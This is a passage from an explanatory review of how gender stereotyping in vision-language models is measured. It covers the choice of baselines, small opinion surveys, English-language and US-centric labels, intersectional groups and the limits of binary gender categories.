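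Choosing a baseline for objects is even harder, because a researcher could count buyers, owners, users or the people photographed with them. The remaining baselines are an even split, the training data and people's opinions. Comparing a model with its training data can show whether the model amplifies an imbalance, but not whether the imbalance was fair. People's opinions can show which links they recognise as stereotypes, but not what percentage of the people associated with handbags should be women.

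### Whose stereotypes the lists record

Opinions also depend on who is asked. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 12 of 23 Americans associated ovens with women. One fewer would have been less than half, yet the researchers used the oven as a stereotyped object in their later experiments. Only 13 people judged the wine glass, and eight associated it with women. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 32% to 86%, so the survey cannot establish whether most Americans would agree, let alone people elsewhere.

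Some of the associations depend on the English language. Participants' reasons for associating cats with women included the phrase "cat lady" and the use of "kitten" and "cougar" for women. The tests also rely on English words. "Nurse" can refer to a woman or a man, but Spanish normally uses *enfermera* for a woman and *enfermero* for a man, so a translated caption may already indicate gender.

Labelling occupations from US labour statistics has another limit, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge for their own list. An occupation can be mostly female in one country and mostly male in another. Suppose a model follows another country's stereotypes exactly, with an association score of 0.5 in the local direction for each of 20 occupations. If the American labels are wrong there for four of them, the average score in the labelled direction is (16 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5) / 20, or 0.3, so the test would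 understate the model's local stereotyping by 40%.

Translating the words or changing the pictures only partly addresses this. Neither the ten-language test by Al Sahili and colleagues nor the nine-region test by Mandal and colleagues began with a list of professions, activities or objects that people in those places had described as stereotyped. To build such a list, researchers would have to ask local people which concepts they associate with each gender, and only then write the captions.

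A single label for women also averages over different groups of women. In the SocialCounterfactuals test, CLIP's gender skew was nearly twice as large on pictures of Indian people as on pictures of Latino people. In Chen and colleagues' income comparisons, Black women lost to almost every other group in some models.

Nearly all the tests sort people into two perceived genders. Smith and colleagues tried to make their edits less binary by using the words "masculine" and "feminine", but many of the pictures were unusable. Chen and colleagues ran a small pilot that included androgynous faces, with 36 pictures for each kind of face. In the education task, the models' answers for androgynous faces were almost the same as for women. In the salary task, the gap between men and androgynous faces was clearly above zero, while the gap between men and women was smaller and uncertain. The results for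 androgynous faces were therefore not halfway between those for men and women, and a test with only men and women would have missed the clearest salary gap in the pilot.
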